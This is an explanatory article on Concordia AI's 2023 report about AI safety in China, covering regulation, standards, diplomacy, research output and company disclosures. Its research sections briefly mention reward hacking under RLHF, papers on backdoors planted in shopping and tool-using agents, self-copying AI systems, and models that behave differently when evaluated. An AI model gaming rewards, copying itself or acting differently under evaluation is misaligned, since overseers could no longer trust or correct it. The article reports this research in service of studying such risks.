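# Concordia AI's "State of AI Safety in China" report of October 2023

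## The report, its publisher and what it means by AI safety

*State of AI Safety in China* surveys how Chinese officials, researchers, companies and the public approach the risks of the most advanced artificial intelligence. Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, published it in English on 23 October 2023, nine days before the British government opened its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In the title, "AI safety" means trying to keep AI systems from causing severe harm, either because somebody misuses them or people lose control of them. The report is about 160 pages long. Concordia AI's founder, Brian Tse, said in a 2024 interview with the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, that the team had expected to write about 50.

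It covers six subjects, each with its own kind of evidence:

- domestic governance, from regulations, standards, ethics-review rules and experts' draft laws;
- international governance, from speeches and diplomatic texts, among them the Global AI Governance Initiative that President Xi Jinping had announced five days before publication;
- technical safety research, from the papers of Chinese laboratories;
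- expert views on risk, from conference talks and open letters;
- self-governance by companies and laboratories, from their ethics principles and what they disclosed about the models they released;
- public opinion, from existing surveys.

### Concordia AI

Tse is both founder and chief executive. SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025), a biography on a Singapore government website, mentions his earlier career as an investment banker at J.P. Morgan and his time as senior adviser to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of technology companies and research groups. The firm's older name, Concordia Consulting, appears in GovAI's *Brian Tse*, a profile by a research centre on AI governance, and was still part of the web address of the 2023 report.

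In the Carnegie Council interview, Tse presented the 2023 report with Kwan Yee Ng, who studied international relations in London and Beijing. Ng manages the firm's engagement with the United Nations, the AI safety summits and unofficial diplomatic dialogues, according to Oxford AIGI's *Kwan Yee Ng*. Ng said in the interview that a colleague, Jason Zhou, was updating the report. That update, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), lists Zhou, Ng and Tse as authors.

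*State of AI Safety in China* describes Concordia AI as a "certified social enterprise" and the only one in China that focuses on AI safety and governance. A social enterprise is a business with a public purpose, but the term doesn't specify its exact corporate form. *Brian Tse*, published by the Bush China Foundation, calls the firm a startup.

Concordia AI has disclosed little about its funding. It has stated since *AI Safety in China #1*, the first issue of its newsletter, that no government or political group funds it. In the 2024 edition of the report, Zhou, Ng and Tse add that it has taken consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. They disclose this as a potential conflict of interest and state that none of the work was related to the report. They do not name the companies, so a reader cannot tell whether a company under review was also a client. They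 also give no sums and do not mention foundations or private donors.

Concordia AI also works with the institutions it describes. In June 2023 it co-hosted a day of safety talks at the Beijing Academy of AI's conference, and it later took the post of deputy chief expert on the safety committee of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), a state-backed association. In 2025 it published a risk management framework with Shanghai AI Lab, which AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes as a key state-backed laboratory. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) has three co-authors who work for Z.AI, the developer formerly called Zhipu AI.

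Zhou, Ng and Tse see this closeness as an advantage because it lets them learn things that outsiders miss. It also gives them a reason to stay on good terms with the people they assess, but their assessments do not seem lenient. In 2024 they judged that Zhipu AI publicly treated safety as a matter of toxic or controversial content rather than the gravest risks, and that Shanghai AI Lab had not shown how it measured one of its claimed safety improvements.

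The newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, began a few months before the report and was meant to appear every two weeks. It had more than 700 subscribers by May 2024, and Concordia AI was still publishing it in October 2026. The fourth issue came out late because the team was finishing the report, and its footnotes cite specific pages of the report for background. Translation is a large part of Concordia AI's other work. The firm runs a website of translated writings by Chinese experts, and for Stanford's DigiChina project it led the English translation of a draft AI law written by Chinese scholars.

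### Why the report appeared when it did

Debate about advanced AI grew quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Ng told the Carnegie Council that some influential people framed AI development as a zero-sum contest between China and Western countries. They argued that China did not care about the risks or was unlikely to act on them. If China would never restrain itself, restraint by Western countries would seem to give China an advantage, and a summit that included both would seem pointless.

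It is hard to say how widespread the view was. *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024), an article in the Shanghai-based English-language magazine Sixth Tone, likewise mentions a belief outside China that the country is uninterested in AI risks. In a later opinion piece for Time, *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, Tse still found the argument throughout American policy and technology circles. But these descriptions come from people who think the view is wrong, and they may make it sound cruder or more common than it was.

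Tse told the Carnegie Council that the report was a response to an imbalance of information. Chinese specialists follow the European Union's AI Act and OpenAI's safety work day by day, Tse said, while their foreign counterparts often know very little about the equivalent work in China. The report was therefore meant for foreign readers from the start, and Concordia AI released only an accompanying article in Chinese.

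In the summer of 2023, British experts and policymakers were debating whether to invite China to the summit, and Concordia AI argued publicly that they should. The report was therefore part of a campaign as well as a survey, and its publisher had a reason to look for signs of Chinese activity. Concordia AI nevertheless acknowledged in the executive summary that China was not using its regulatory tools against the gravest AI risks, that Chinese laboratories were largely passive about governing themselves, and that data on public opinion were scarce.

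Concordia AI wrote that it knew of no earlier attempt to map the whole field. English readers already had good work on parts of it, but no single source that brought together regulations, laboratories' papers and scientists' speeches. The existing work included a Carnegie Endowment study of Chinese AI regulation that Concordia AI recommended, DigiChina's translations, and ChinAI, a newsletter in which the political scientist Jeffrey Ding translates Chinese writing on AI.

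### Working from public sources

The team worked mostly from Chinese documents, speeches and surveys, and concentrated on material about severe risks from advanced models, Ng told the Carnegie Council. It also consulted experts and supporters in China to make sure that the text was complete and, in Tse's words, "in line with their understanding". Such a check catches mistranslations and missing documents but is less likely to catch a bias that the team shares with the people it consults.

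Concordia AI puts the Chinese terms next to many of its English translations, so readers who know Chinese can check them. This is useful even where an official English name exists. The AIIA calls one of its projects "Deep Alignment" in English, but Concordia AI pointed out that a direct translation of the Chinese name would be "AI Value Alignment Partnership Plan".

Public sources contain only what people chose to publish, and a laboratory may test a model for dangerous abilities without publishing the results. Zhou, Ng and Tse noted in the 2024 edition that the technical paper for DeepSeek-V2, a model by the Chinese company DeepSeek, does not discuss testing against safety benchmarks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) lists among its references a later South China Morning Post story in which an unnamed source said that DeepSeek was evaluating its models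 for "frontier risks". The story does not prove that DeepSeek ran such tests on DeepSeek-V2, but it shows why the lack of any mention of tests in a technical paper is weak evidence that none were done.

The opposite error is to take a public statement at face value. The payments company Ant Group claimed in December 2023 that nearly 20% of its large-model technical staff worked on ethics. Zhou, Ng and Tse reported the figure and added that outsiders could not verify it. Speeches pose a milder version of this problem, since a minister who calls for human control over AI may be announcing a policy, seeking foreign approval or repeating an agreed phrase.

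Public statements also do not establish a country's position. *China x AI Reference List* (2025), a guide for researchers on which Zhou and Ding gave feedback, warns against any source that claims "China does X". Even the party-state is a collection of bodies and people with their own aims. The report's six-part survey partly reflects this by separating regulators from scientists and companies, but it cannot show how these groups argue with one another in private or whose views prevail.

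The 2023 report listed 13 notable groups in safety research. The 2024 edition used stricter criteria and listed 11, although Concordia AI thought that interest had grown. A group now needed a researcher who was among the last two or three authors, usually the senior ones, on at least three papers about the safety of frontier models. Five groups dropped out, two merged into one, and four were added.

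### Frontier AI, alignment and RLHF

"Frontier AI" covers the most capable general-purpose models, which can write, program, translate and do many other tasks, and narrow systems with a dangerous speciality, such as tools for bioengineering. The 2024 edition classes GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 as frontier AI, but not the older GPT-3. It classes AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as narrow, low-risk systems. Such examples become outdated quickly because the boundary moves as models improve.

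"Frontier AI risks" are the severe harms that such systems might cause. Ng's examples were large-scale disinformation, cyberattacks, the misuse of synthetic biology and, further off, autonomous systems that escape human control. Unemployment through automation is not among them. Ng called it very important, but the authors were not studying it.

Alignment means making an AI system's behaviour match human intentions and values. Intentions and values can conflict. A model that does exactly what its user intends will help a user who intends to make a poison, so developers who want a safe model have to design it to take other people's interests into account.

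Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common alignment technique, and the 2023 report found that Chinese laboratories relied mainly on variants of it. In RLHF, people compare two answers from a model to the same question and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to give each answer a score, *r*. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))), so equal scores mean a 50% chance and a two-point lead means about 88%. Developers then adjust the original model so that its answers score higher.

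The result of RLHF depends on what the people comparing answers notice and reward. They can teach a model to be polite and to refuse crude requests, but they cannot easily mark down errors they miss. A model may also learn to earn high scores without doing what its makers wanted, which is called reward hacking. A laboratory's use of RLHF is therefore evidence that it tried to shape the model's behaviour, but not that it checked whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

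### One Chinese word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security". Zhou, Ng and Tse use "safety" for protection against broadly harmful consequences of AI, such as accidents and misuse, and "security" for protecting AI systems themselves against attack. Sixth Tone also includes "content security" under security. This means keeping forbidden material, including material forbidden for political reasons, out of a system's output, which neither English word suggests.

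The Chinese word *anquan* can be translated as "safety" or "security". On 11 October 2023, TC260, the Chinese committee for cybersecurity standards, issued a draft standard for generative AI with *anquan* in its title. Concordia AI translated this as "Basic security requirements", and *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) likewise refers to the final text as "AI Security Requirements". However, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* cites a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, as "Basic Safety Requirements". The choice of word matters because English readers may expect "safety" requirements to include tests for dangerous abilities and "security" requirements to include defences against hackers.

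The draft lists 31 risks under five headings, including violations of "socialist core values", discrimination and infringements of other people's rights. Providers would have to check 4,000 items of training data by hand and find at least 96% acceptable, then ask the model 1,000 test questions and get acceptable answers to at least 90%. Concordia AI concluded that the draft did not address frontier risks, though regulators could later use the same kind of test for them.

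A white paper from 2019 could be misunderstood in the opposite way. The 2023 report cites it as a TC260 paper on "AI safety/security" which warns that autonomy could lead to "self-improvement" by algorithms, a classic worry about losing control of AI. CESI's *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper 2019 Edition* (2019) appears to be the same document in English. Someone looking for early Chinese concern about loss of control might well overlook that title.

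Always choosing "safety" as the translation would make China look like a country with extensive rules on AI safety, while always choosing "security" would hide some of the concern that exists. Concordia AI writes "safety/security" where the meaning is unclear. Ding told Sixth Tone that precision about context matters, but also that security rules can be a building block for dealing with more advanced AI. Ding's example was the algorithm registry, a filing system for certain algorithms that the government introduced in 2022. Translation cannot settle whether a tool counts as evidence of AI safety just because it could be used for that purpose.

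English-language sources still translate *anquan* differently. When a government think tank published a report on AI *anquan* in November 2025, ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* translated the subject as "AI Safety/Security", while *AI Safety in China #24*, from Concordia AI's own newsletter, called it a report on AI safety.

### What lies outside the scope

The 2024 edition defines its scope most explicitly. Zhou, Ng and Tse leave out the protection of AI models against theft, the security of their data and the physical security of the places where companies develop them. They keep two topics that involve both safety and security: the use of AI for cyberattacks or for biological and chemical weapons, and the ability of models to withstand inputs designed to make them fail. They also exclude lethal autonomous weapons to concentrate on non-military risks.

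The 2023 report has much the same focus. Its executive summary separates standards on security and robustness from action on frontier risks, and uses the term "safety/security" for the government's reviews of algorithms. In an interview before the 2024 edition came out, the Carnegie Council's interviewer, who had read the report, suggested that it did not deal with military applications at all. Ng agreed and explained that the subject was somewhat outside the team's expertise.

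## What laws, standards and diplomatic statements showed

Concordia AI's main finding on Chinese regulation was that the country had "powerful" domestic tools, which the authorities were not using against frontier AI risks but could use in future. The finding appears in the report's executive summary, reproduced in the forum post *New report on the state of AI safety in China*. A few months earlier, Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank, had similarly described China's algorithm registry as "regulatory scaffolding" that makes each new regulation easier to build. How useful these tools could be against frontier risks depends on what each one requires companies to do, and when.

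### The algorithm registry and security reviews

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which oversees online content and data security, runs the algorithm registry. The registry began in March 2022 with recommendation algorithms, the programs that choose what a user sees next. A company whose algorithm could sway public opinion had ten working days after launch to file the algorithm's type, its field of use and a self-assessment. It also had to carry out a security assessment. Regulators included both requirements in rules for synthetic media in late 2022 and for generative AI in July 2023.

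The July 2023 rules were less strict than the April draft. Concordia AI noted at the time that regulators had dropped a requirement that training data and generated content be true and accurate, and that they appeared to have exempted research not open to the public.

On paper, a filing after launch is a notification. In practice the CAC has gone much further with chatbots, according to Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk. The pseudonymous author interviewed Chinese lawyers in spring 2024 who had guided companies through the process. They described two procedures. The ordinary algorithm filing is largely a formality, but generative AI products for the public usually go through a second one:

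1. The company submits a security self-assessment, its rules for labelling data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
2. It opens test accounts so that the provincial cyberspace authority can try the model before release.
3. Officials, or outside testers working for them, examine the model's answers.
4. If the answers do not satisfy them, the company adjusts the model and the officials test it again.
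5. The CAC accepts the filing and the company launches the product, but the two stay in contact.

No company formally fails, but a company can repeat this process for a long time. The CAC had counted 190 successful filings by August 2024, but it doesn't publish the number of companies still trying.

Scholars disagree about whether registration amounts to licensing. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang (2024) reported that, according to lawyers, many firms only had to register. She warned that lenient regulation could lag behind the technology until accidents or even disasters happened. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argued that regulators had turned registration into something like licensing by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan's reading for public chatbots, although the lawyers contradicted one another on some details and the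 procedure kept changing. Concordia AI also likened the process to licensing in its review of 2024.

The interviews therefore support the claim that the tools are powerful, since Chinese officials can test a chatbot before its public release and keep it off the market. But these powers apply to public services, so a laboratory that trains a model and uses it only internally doesn't go through the second procedure, even though people could lose control of a system there too. One lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was also struggling with the number of filings and was thinking of reserving the thorough procedure for a smaller group of high-risk models.

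### Inside the draft standard of October 2023

For a company's security assessment, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) allows at most 160 failures in a sample of 4,000 training items and 100 in 1,000 test answers. A training item fails if it contains any of the 31 listed risks.

Few of those risks come anywhere near frontier AI risks:

| Heading | Risks | Examples | Nearest link to frontier AI risks |
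|---|---|---|---|
| Socialist core values | 8 | Subversion of state power, separatism, harm to the state's image, terrorism, obscenity, false information | Promoting terrorism, which is different from giving practical help with an attack |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, occupation | None |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright, trade secrets, unfair competition | None |
| Other people's rights | 7 | Health, reputation, privacy, use of a person's likeness | Danger to someone's physical health |
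| Special types of service | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or unhelpful answers in uses such as medicine | Mistakes in critical infrastructure, though not attacks on it |

The first heading contains the political risks, along with some that are not narrowly political, such as incitement to violence or ethnic hatred, which many countries restrict. None of the 31 entries concerns loss of human control, cyberattacks or help with building biological or chemical weapons.

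TC260 could easily add biological weapons to its list of risks, but the draft's thresholds would make the entry nearly useless. The draft requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with at least 50 for each risk under the first two headings and 20 for each of the others. In a bank of the minimum size, the eight risks under socialist core values would take up at least 400 questions, or 20%, and a model that got all of those wrong would fail. If biological weapons were added as a 32nd risk with 20 questions, a random draw of 1,000 would include about ten of them, and a model that gave dangerous help every time could still score 99%.

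The check on training data has the same weakness. If one item in 100,000 contained useful instructions for making a weapon, a random sample of 4,000 would include such an item only about 4% of the time. The draft adds a larger, software-assisted check of at least a tenth of the data, but the compulsory keywords cover only the first two headings. An average pass rate suits faults that each do a little harm, but regulators would need a separate test, with almost no tolerance for failure, for a rare fault that could do enormous harm.

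### A proposed law with permits

The expert draft of a national AI law went further than the registry. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state-overseen think tank, wrote it and published it in August 2023 as *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)*. It centers on a "negative list" of risky products and services. Anyone who wanted to research, develop or offer something on the list would first need a government permit. For everything else, the provider would only have to file some information within ten working days of launch.

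To get a permit, a company would have to show that it had staff with expertise in human supervision, technical measures to keep the AI "safe and controllable", and emergency plans suited to the risk. A Chinese citizen would have to be in charge. The regulator would check the application within ten working days and normally decide within 45 days. It could suspend the permit after a major incident, and the company would have to reapply if a technical improvement changed the risks. A company working without a permit could be fined up to 4% of its previous year's revenue.

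Two further duties come close to what researchers on frontier AI risks ask for. Providers on the list would have to make sure people could intervene or take over at any time while a system runs by itself. Developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which others build products, would have to set up an independent supervisory body made up mostly of outsiders.

But the scholars left the negative list empty. They proposed that the regulator fill it according to an AI system's importance and the harm that would follow if somebody attacked, tampered with, destroyed or illegally obtained it. That wording fits theft and misuse better than harm a model causes without outside interference. Concordia AI found another hint of concern, though a weak one, in the drafters' accompanying statement, which mentions "emergent" properties of models.

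In *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law*, a collection of comments, Graham Webster and Zhou both cautioned that the proposal was an early step. Webster, who introduced the collection, recalled that a team of scholars had drafted a privacy law in 2005, but the law that took effect in 2021 contains little of their text. Mingli Shi worried that a long or vague list could hold back technical progress. Shi also doubted that the proposed National AI Office could coordinate China's competing regulators unless the government gave the office real powers and limited those of the regulators.

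### Ethics reviews before development

In October 2023 the Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other government departments finished their rules for ethics reviews in science and technology. An institution that works on AI in an ethically sensitive field must form a committee of at least seven people to review the work. Researchers tell the committee the project's purpose, its risks and how they plan to reduce them.

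Some projects also need an independent expert review, which local or ministerial authorities must arrange before development begins. These projects include algorithms that can mobilise public opinion, and highly autonomous decision-making systems that pose risks to safety or health. Concordia AI pointed out that the second category could cover a wide range of AI, and that reviews during research and development were unusual in Chinese regulation.

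Because the review happens early, it can reach a dangerous project that never becomes a public product, which is its main advantage over the registry. Its weak point is that an institution's own committee normally judges any work outside the expert-review list. Concordia AI therefore wrote that the system's importance would depend on how strictly the authorities enforced it.

### Public safety or political control

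One objection to the list of 31 risks is that what China calls AI safety is mainly political control. Alex Colville argued this in the summer of 2025 for the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media. The standards the CAC released that March still listed 31 main risks, with violations of socialist core values at the top. They required companies to have at least 2,000 test questions and update them every month. Colville also examined sample questions that one of the bodies behind the standard had helped write. According to these samples, a model should recognise that advocating human rights can threaten state power and that some academic research counts as extremism.

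Colville then asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Those from Zhipu AI and DeepSeek named none and praised the government's efforts. Alibaba's model named some, but also recommended government initiatives. The test was small, with three models and a few questions, but other evidence is consistent with it. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* cites several assessments in which Chinese models refused or evaded politically sensitive questions, and some in which they distorted information about Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

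The usual reply is that regulators can use the same tools for other risks. Jeffrey Ding, for example, told Sixth Tone that security rules can be a building block for governing more advanced AI. Concordia AI's Kwan Yee Ng gave a more specific example in the 2024 talk *AI Policy in China*, saying that if officials began to worry that AI could help people develop biological weapons, they could ask companies to cover that risk in the self-assessments they already file.

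Colville gives strong evidence of what the rules do now, but it does not refute a claim about what they could do. If anything, a state that can make companies retrain a chatbot over its answers about Taiwan has shown that it can do the same over answers about pathogens. This argument applies best to the administrative powers, such as the duty to file, officials' access before release and their power to delay a launch. It applies less well to the tests, because a content test checks how a model answers ordinary questions, while a test for dangerous abilities has to establish what the model can do for a skilled person trying to get round its safeguards. That requires biologists and security specialists in addition to people who know the party's positions.

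Colville also raised a problem that the reply does not address. Some researchers consider AI that helps authoritarian governments shape public opinion a catastrophic risk, so in their view a stronger registry could reduce one such risk while increasing another.

### What regulators changed after 2023

The standard TC260 completed in 2024 mentioned long-term risks but gave companies no concrete measures against them. Ng noted that a further draft, in May 2024, did not specify such risks. The version that took effect on 1 November 2025 again listed 31 risks. The standard is the most direct test of Concordia AI's claim, and it was adapted very little in two years.

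The legislature revised the Cybersecurity Law for the first time in October 2025. A new Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethical guidelines and strengthening the monitoring of risks, but it gives companies no detailed duties. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* points out that the article belongs to a chapter on what the state will support and promote. Lawyers writing in The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* nevertheless see it as a legal basis for later rules.

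A month later the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, published a report on AI safety. It ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority, according to *AI Safety in China #24*. CAICT's priorities are a fair guide to what companies will have to measure because, although it does not make law, it plays a central role in writing standards and testing models.

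TC260 moved faster on guidance than on tests. Its first AI Safety Governance Framework, released in September 2024, included frontier risks, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* reported. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found growing concern in the framework's second edition about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. They took the contributions of specialists from leading laboratories, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei as a sign that the framework could become a foundation for later policy.

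The third edition, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), came out on 14 September 2026. TC260 prepared it under the CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). In the preface, the committee writes that AI has begun to show a self-accelerating pattern of recursive self-improvement, and that people need to watch whether its speed and direction will escape their control. One of the framework's five principles is to prevent loss of control, and an appendix sets out how to manage the risks of AI agents, which carry out tasks rather than just answer questions. Yet the committee also calls innovation and development the first priority. The framework is guidance, so a company does not break the law merely by ignoring it.

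Testing has also begun to change. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* describes a major state-backed testing institution that added frontier risks and agent safety to its benchmark in 2026, and a new AI safety working group in China's main AI standards body. ChinAI reported that CAICT invited companies to register their models for a round of safety assessments that summer, after which it would issue certificates and publicise the results. Inviting companies is much weaker than requiring assessment before release, but it gives the testers practice they would need to run a mandatory system.

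The ethics reviews now have firmer rules specifically for AI. CnTechPost's *China tightens AI oversight with new ethics review and service rules* (2026) reports that the authorities must organise expert reviews for highly autonomous decision-making systems and for models that can mobilise public opinion. But developers can skip the expert review if they already have regulatory approval in the relevant area. If approval under the content rules counts, the exemption could weaken the only tool that applies before a model is finished.

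China still has no national AI law. Legislators included one in their work plans for 2025 and 2026, but The Legal 500 found no official draft. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13* notes that a second group of scholars, under Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law, chose in 2024 not to include a negative list of risky uses that need permits in its own draft. So even the experts did not agree on the licensing idea that the 2023 report singled out. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning commission, promised to speed up work on a comprehensive law and to create safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). The remarks Caixin reported included no date for a draft.

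### Human control and the United Nations

Chinese diplomats addressed frontier AI risks more directly than the domestic rules did. At the UN Security Council's first formal meeting on AI, in July 2023, Ambassador Zhang Jun called for people to keep the ability to "press the stop button at critical moments". He also warned that terrorists or extremists might misuse AI.

China's Global AI Governance Initiative raised both concerns again that October. It calls on AI researchers and developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It also urges countries to work together against misuse by terrorists, "extreme forces" and international criminal groups, and supports a testing system based on risk levels. Concordia AI called the initiative the most comprehensive document China had issued on international AI governance, and thought the passage on terrorism might signal an interest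 in sharing information.

The initiative sets no threshold at which a developer must stop, and it does not require anyone to prove that a system is under control. The only misusers it names are non-state groups, so the passage on terrorism does not limit governments. Much of the rest concerns national sovereignty, every country's equal right to develop AI, and a larger role for developing countries.

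Those aims help explain why China preferred to discuss AI at the UN, where developing countries have many votes. The initiative supports talks within the UN framework about a new international institution, but does not describe what the institution would do. Concordia AI concluded that successful cooperation with China would depend on choosing the right forum. China did not insist on the UN, since it signed the Bletchley Declaration at the British summit in November 2023. It also could not make the UN route work alone. At a Security Council meeting in 2025, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally.

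China has since helped to build a separate institution, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Its legislators ratified the agreement to establish the organization on 6 November 2026, according to People's Daily's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). President Xi Jinping has also raised the concern about human control. In July 2026 he called for constant improvement of "measures to forestall loss of control", as quoted in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo in which the American research institute MIRI collects statements favourable to cooperation. Xi also asked for laws, technical monitoring and emergency response systems. His list is more specific than the list in the 2023 initiative, and China's regulators have only partly put it into effect.

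## What research papers, companies, experts and opinion surveys showed

Chinese regulators required little of developers on frontier AI risks in 2023, so most work on those risks was voluntary. Concordia AI looked for this work in laboratories' papers, companies' disclosures about their models, and scientists' speeches and open letters. It also gathered opinion surveys on how the public weighed AI's benefits against its dangers. The papers provided the strongest evidence, and the surveys provided by far the weakest.

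### Safety research

In the year before October 2023, at least thirteen notable Chinese laboratories released preprints on AI safety. They relied mainly on variants of RLHF to shape how models behave. Concordia AI thought their work on robustness, a model's ability to withstand inputs designed to make it fail, was notable by international standards. Several groups also studied interpretability, or explaining what happens inside a model, but mostly in computer vision rather than in language models. Others wrote safety tests for Chinese language models, but these did not focus on dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a weapon.

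For the 2024 edition, Zhou, Ng and Tse built a dataset that made it possible to follow the trend. They collected papers from April 2023 to May 2024 to which Chinese authors had contributed substantially, and kept only those on large models or on AI for science. This rule excluded many safety papers on smaller models, including much of the interpretability research. The dataset still grew quickly, and the 2026 edition reported far higher numbers:

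| Period | Chinese papers on frontier AI safety per month |
|---|---|
| Seven months from spring 2023 | 6 on average |
| Following six months, to spring 2024 | Nearly 15 on average |
| June 2025 | About 36 |
| April 2026 | 57 |

The last two figures appear in EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Each covers a single month, so a conference deadline could raise or lower either one, but chance is unlikely to explain a more than ninefold rise in three years.

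Despite this growth, the list of key groups shrank from 13 to 11 between the first two editions because Concordia AI applied a stricter minimum of three papers. It also merged two groups at Tsinghua University, where Huang Minlie led the relevant research. The four additions were ByteDance's Responsible AI team, a computer vision laboratory at Peking University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University's AI Security Lab and Tsinghua's natural language processing laboratory. By 2026 the list had 28 groups. A three-paper minimum is easier to meet when everyone publishes more, so the longer list partly reflects the same growth in papers.

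"Chinese" is a loose label here. The 2024 list includes Microsoft Research Asia, which belongs to an American company, and ByteDance's researchers in the United States did its relevant work. AI research grew everywhere in these years, so the number of safety papers alone doesn't show whether Chinese researchers devoted a larger share of their effort to safety.

The counts also don't measure quality. Zhou, Ng and Tse tried to assess it using honours, and found that eight of the 11 groups had a senior safety researcher who had won or been nominated for a best-paper award, or who ranked among the most cited 2% of scientists in their field. They acknowledged that such measures are incomplete and lag behind current work. A researcher may also have earned the honour for work unrelated to safety.

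The papers' subjects are better evidence of a change. By May 2024 Shanghai AI Lab had published SALAD-Bench, a set of tests with more than 200 questions in categories such as biological and chemical harms, cyberattacks and malware. Tianjin University's OpenEval tested models for "power-seeking" and "self-awareness". Researchers at Peking University and WeChat AI planted backdoors, hidden triggers for bad behaviour, in AI agents that shop online or use software tools, and the attacks often worked. So the 2023 finding that Chinese tests neglected dangerous capabilities was out of date within months, although question sets cannot measure how much a model would help a skilled attacker.

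By the end of 2024, Concordia AI had recorded more than 40 Chinese safety evaluations, and at least three government-backed research institutions had published frontier safety tests. In *Nathan Goes to China*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution about a trip in July 2026, host Nathan Labenz discusses a Chinese paper from December 2024 on AI systems that copy themselves and another from 2025 on models that behave differently when they are being evaluated. He also describes two papers from March 2026 on the internal workings of language models, an area with little Chinese research in 2023. Labenz finds close Western counterparts for many of these papers. He guesses that researchers in the United States and other English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred safety papers a month, which would put China behind but still at a comparable level.

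Twenty of the 28 groups on the 2026 list are at universities. This gives the field students and secure posts, but academics can usually study a company's model only after its release, when the company has already made the important decisions about training. Public funding started small. In 2024 the National Natural Science Foundation of China invited its first applications for projects on value alignment. The programme was worth 3 million yuan (about $400,000), and only two of its six research directions concerned safety. EconoTimes cites the writer Nick Corvino, who argued in October 2026 that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money", but nobody has published figures that would confirm or refute this.

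### What companies disclosed and promised

Concordia AI called Chinese laboratories' self-governance of frontier AI risks "passive". Many had published general ethics principles since 2018, but these did not address the safety of frontier models. Some described how they had used RLHF on the models they released in 2023. The tests they disclosed mainly covered truthfulness and toxic content.

In December 2023 and January 2024, Alibaba and Tencent published reports that discussed frontier AI safety at length, and Tencent's included a chapter on aligning large models with human values. Zhou, Ng and Tse knew of no earlier such report from a major Chinese laboratory. Zhipu AI's chief scientist, Tang Jie, said he was working on "superalignment", the problem of aligning AI systems more capable than people, but the company had published no research on it by May 2024. In April 2024, Baidu's safety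 and security team wrote about red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The team mentioned biological misuse but treated red-teaming mainly as a way to keep forbidden content out of answers.

Companies also acted through the AIIA, the state-backed industry association. Four central government departments oversee it, so its projects are only partly self-governance. In 2023, Concordia AI saw the association's "Deep Alignment" project as one of the signs of interest. The following spring, *The State of AI Safety in China* still described the alignment work of the association's safety committee as exploratory. By then the committee had published a safety benchmark, mostly about content and data security. Two more unusual categories covered whether a model appeals for rights for itself and whether it shows "anti-humanity tendencies". Both are based on what a model says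 about itself, which may have little to do with how it acts when it controls a computer.

Safety promises became more common from December 2024, when 17 Chinese companies endorsed a set of AI Safety Commitments, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reports. A second round in July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, put slightly more emphasis on preventing frontier risks. AI Frontiers found DeepSeek's absence from that round conspicuous.

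It is hard to check whether the companies keep these promises. The best test is the promise that companies from several countries made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish frameworks for managing the severe risks of their models. By October 2025, none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments, according to AI Frontiers, which also called compliance elsewhere patchy. In 2026, Labenz still counted the missing frameworks as a real failure. His best guess is that Chinese companies and officials both regard setting standards as the government's job, so a company that published its own would be overstepping. Even if he is right, that does not explain why some of the companies promised to publish frameworks.

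Figures on safety disclosure seem to conflict. The Cognitive Revolution reports that five out of ten Chinese companies publish safety evaluations. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It could match a published safety result to a specific model in only 31 cases, or 3.6%, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). In nine cases, the result was available at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases.

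Both counts can be right. The nine developers released about 95 models each on average, so a company that published tests for one flagship model would count as a discloser in the first figure but add very little to the second. The second figure is a poor measure of whether companies keep their promises, because it includes models from before any of the commitments and small variants, not all of which need a full set of tests. The nine results that were ready by launch are more informative, because a test published later cannot help anyone decide whether the release was wise.

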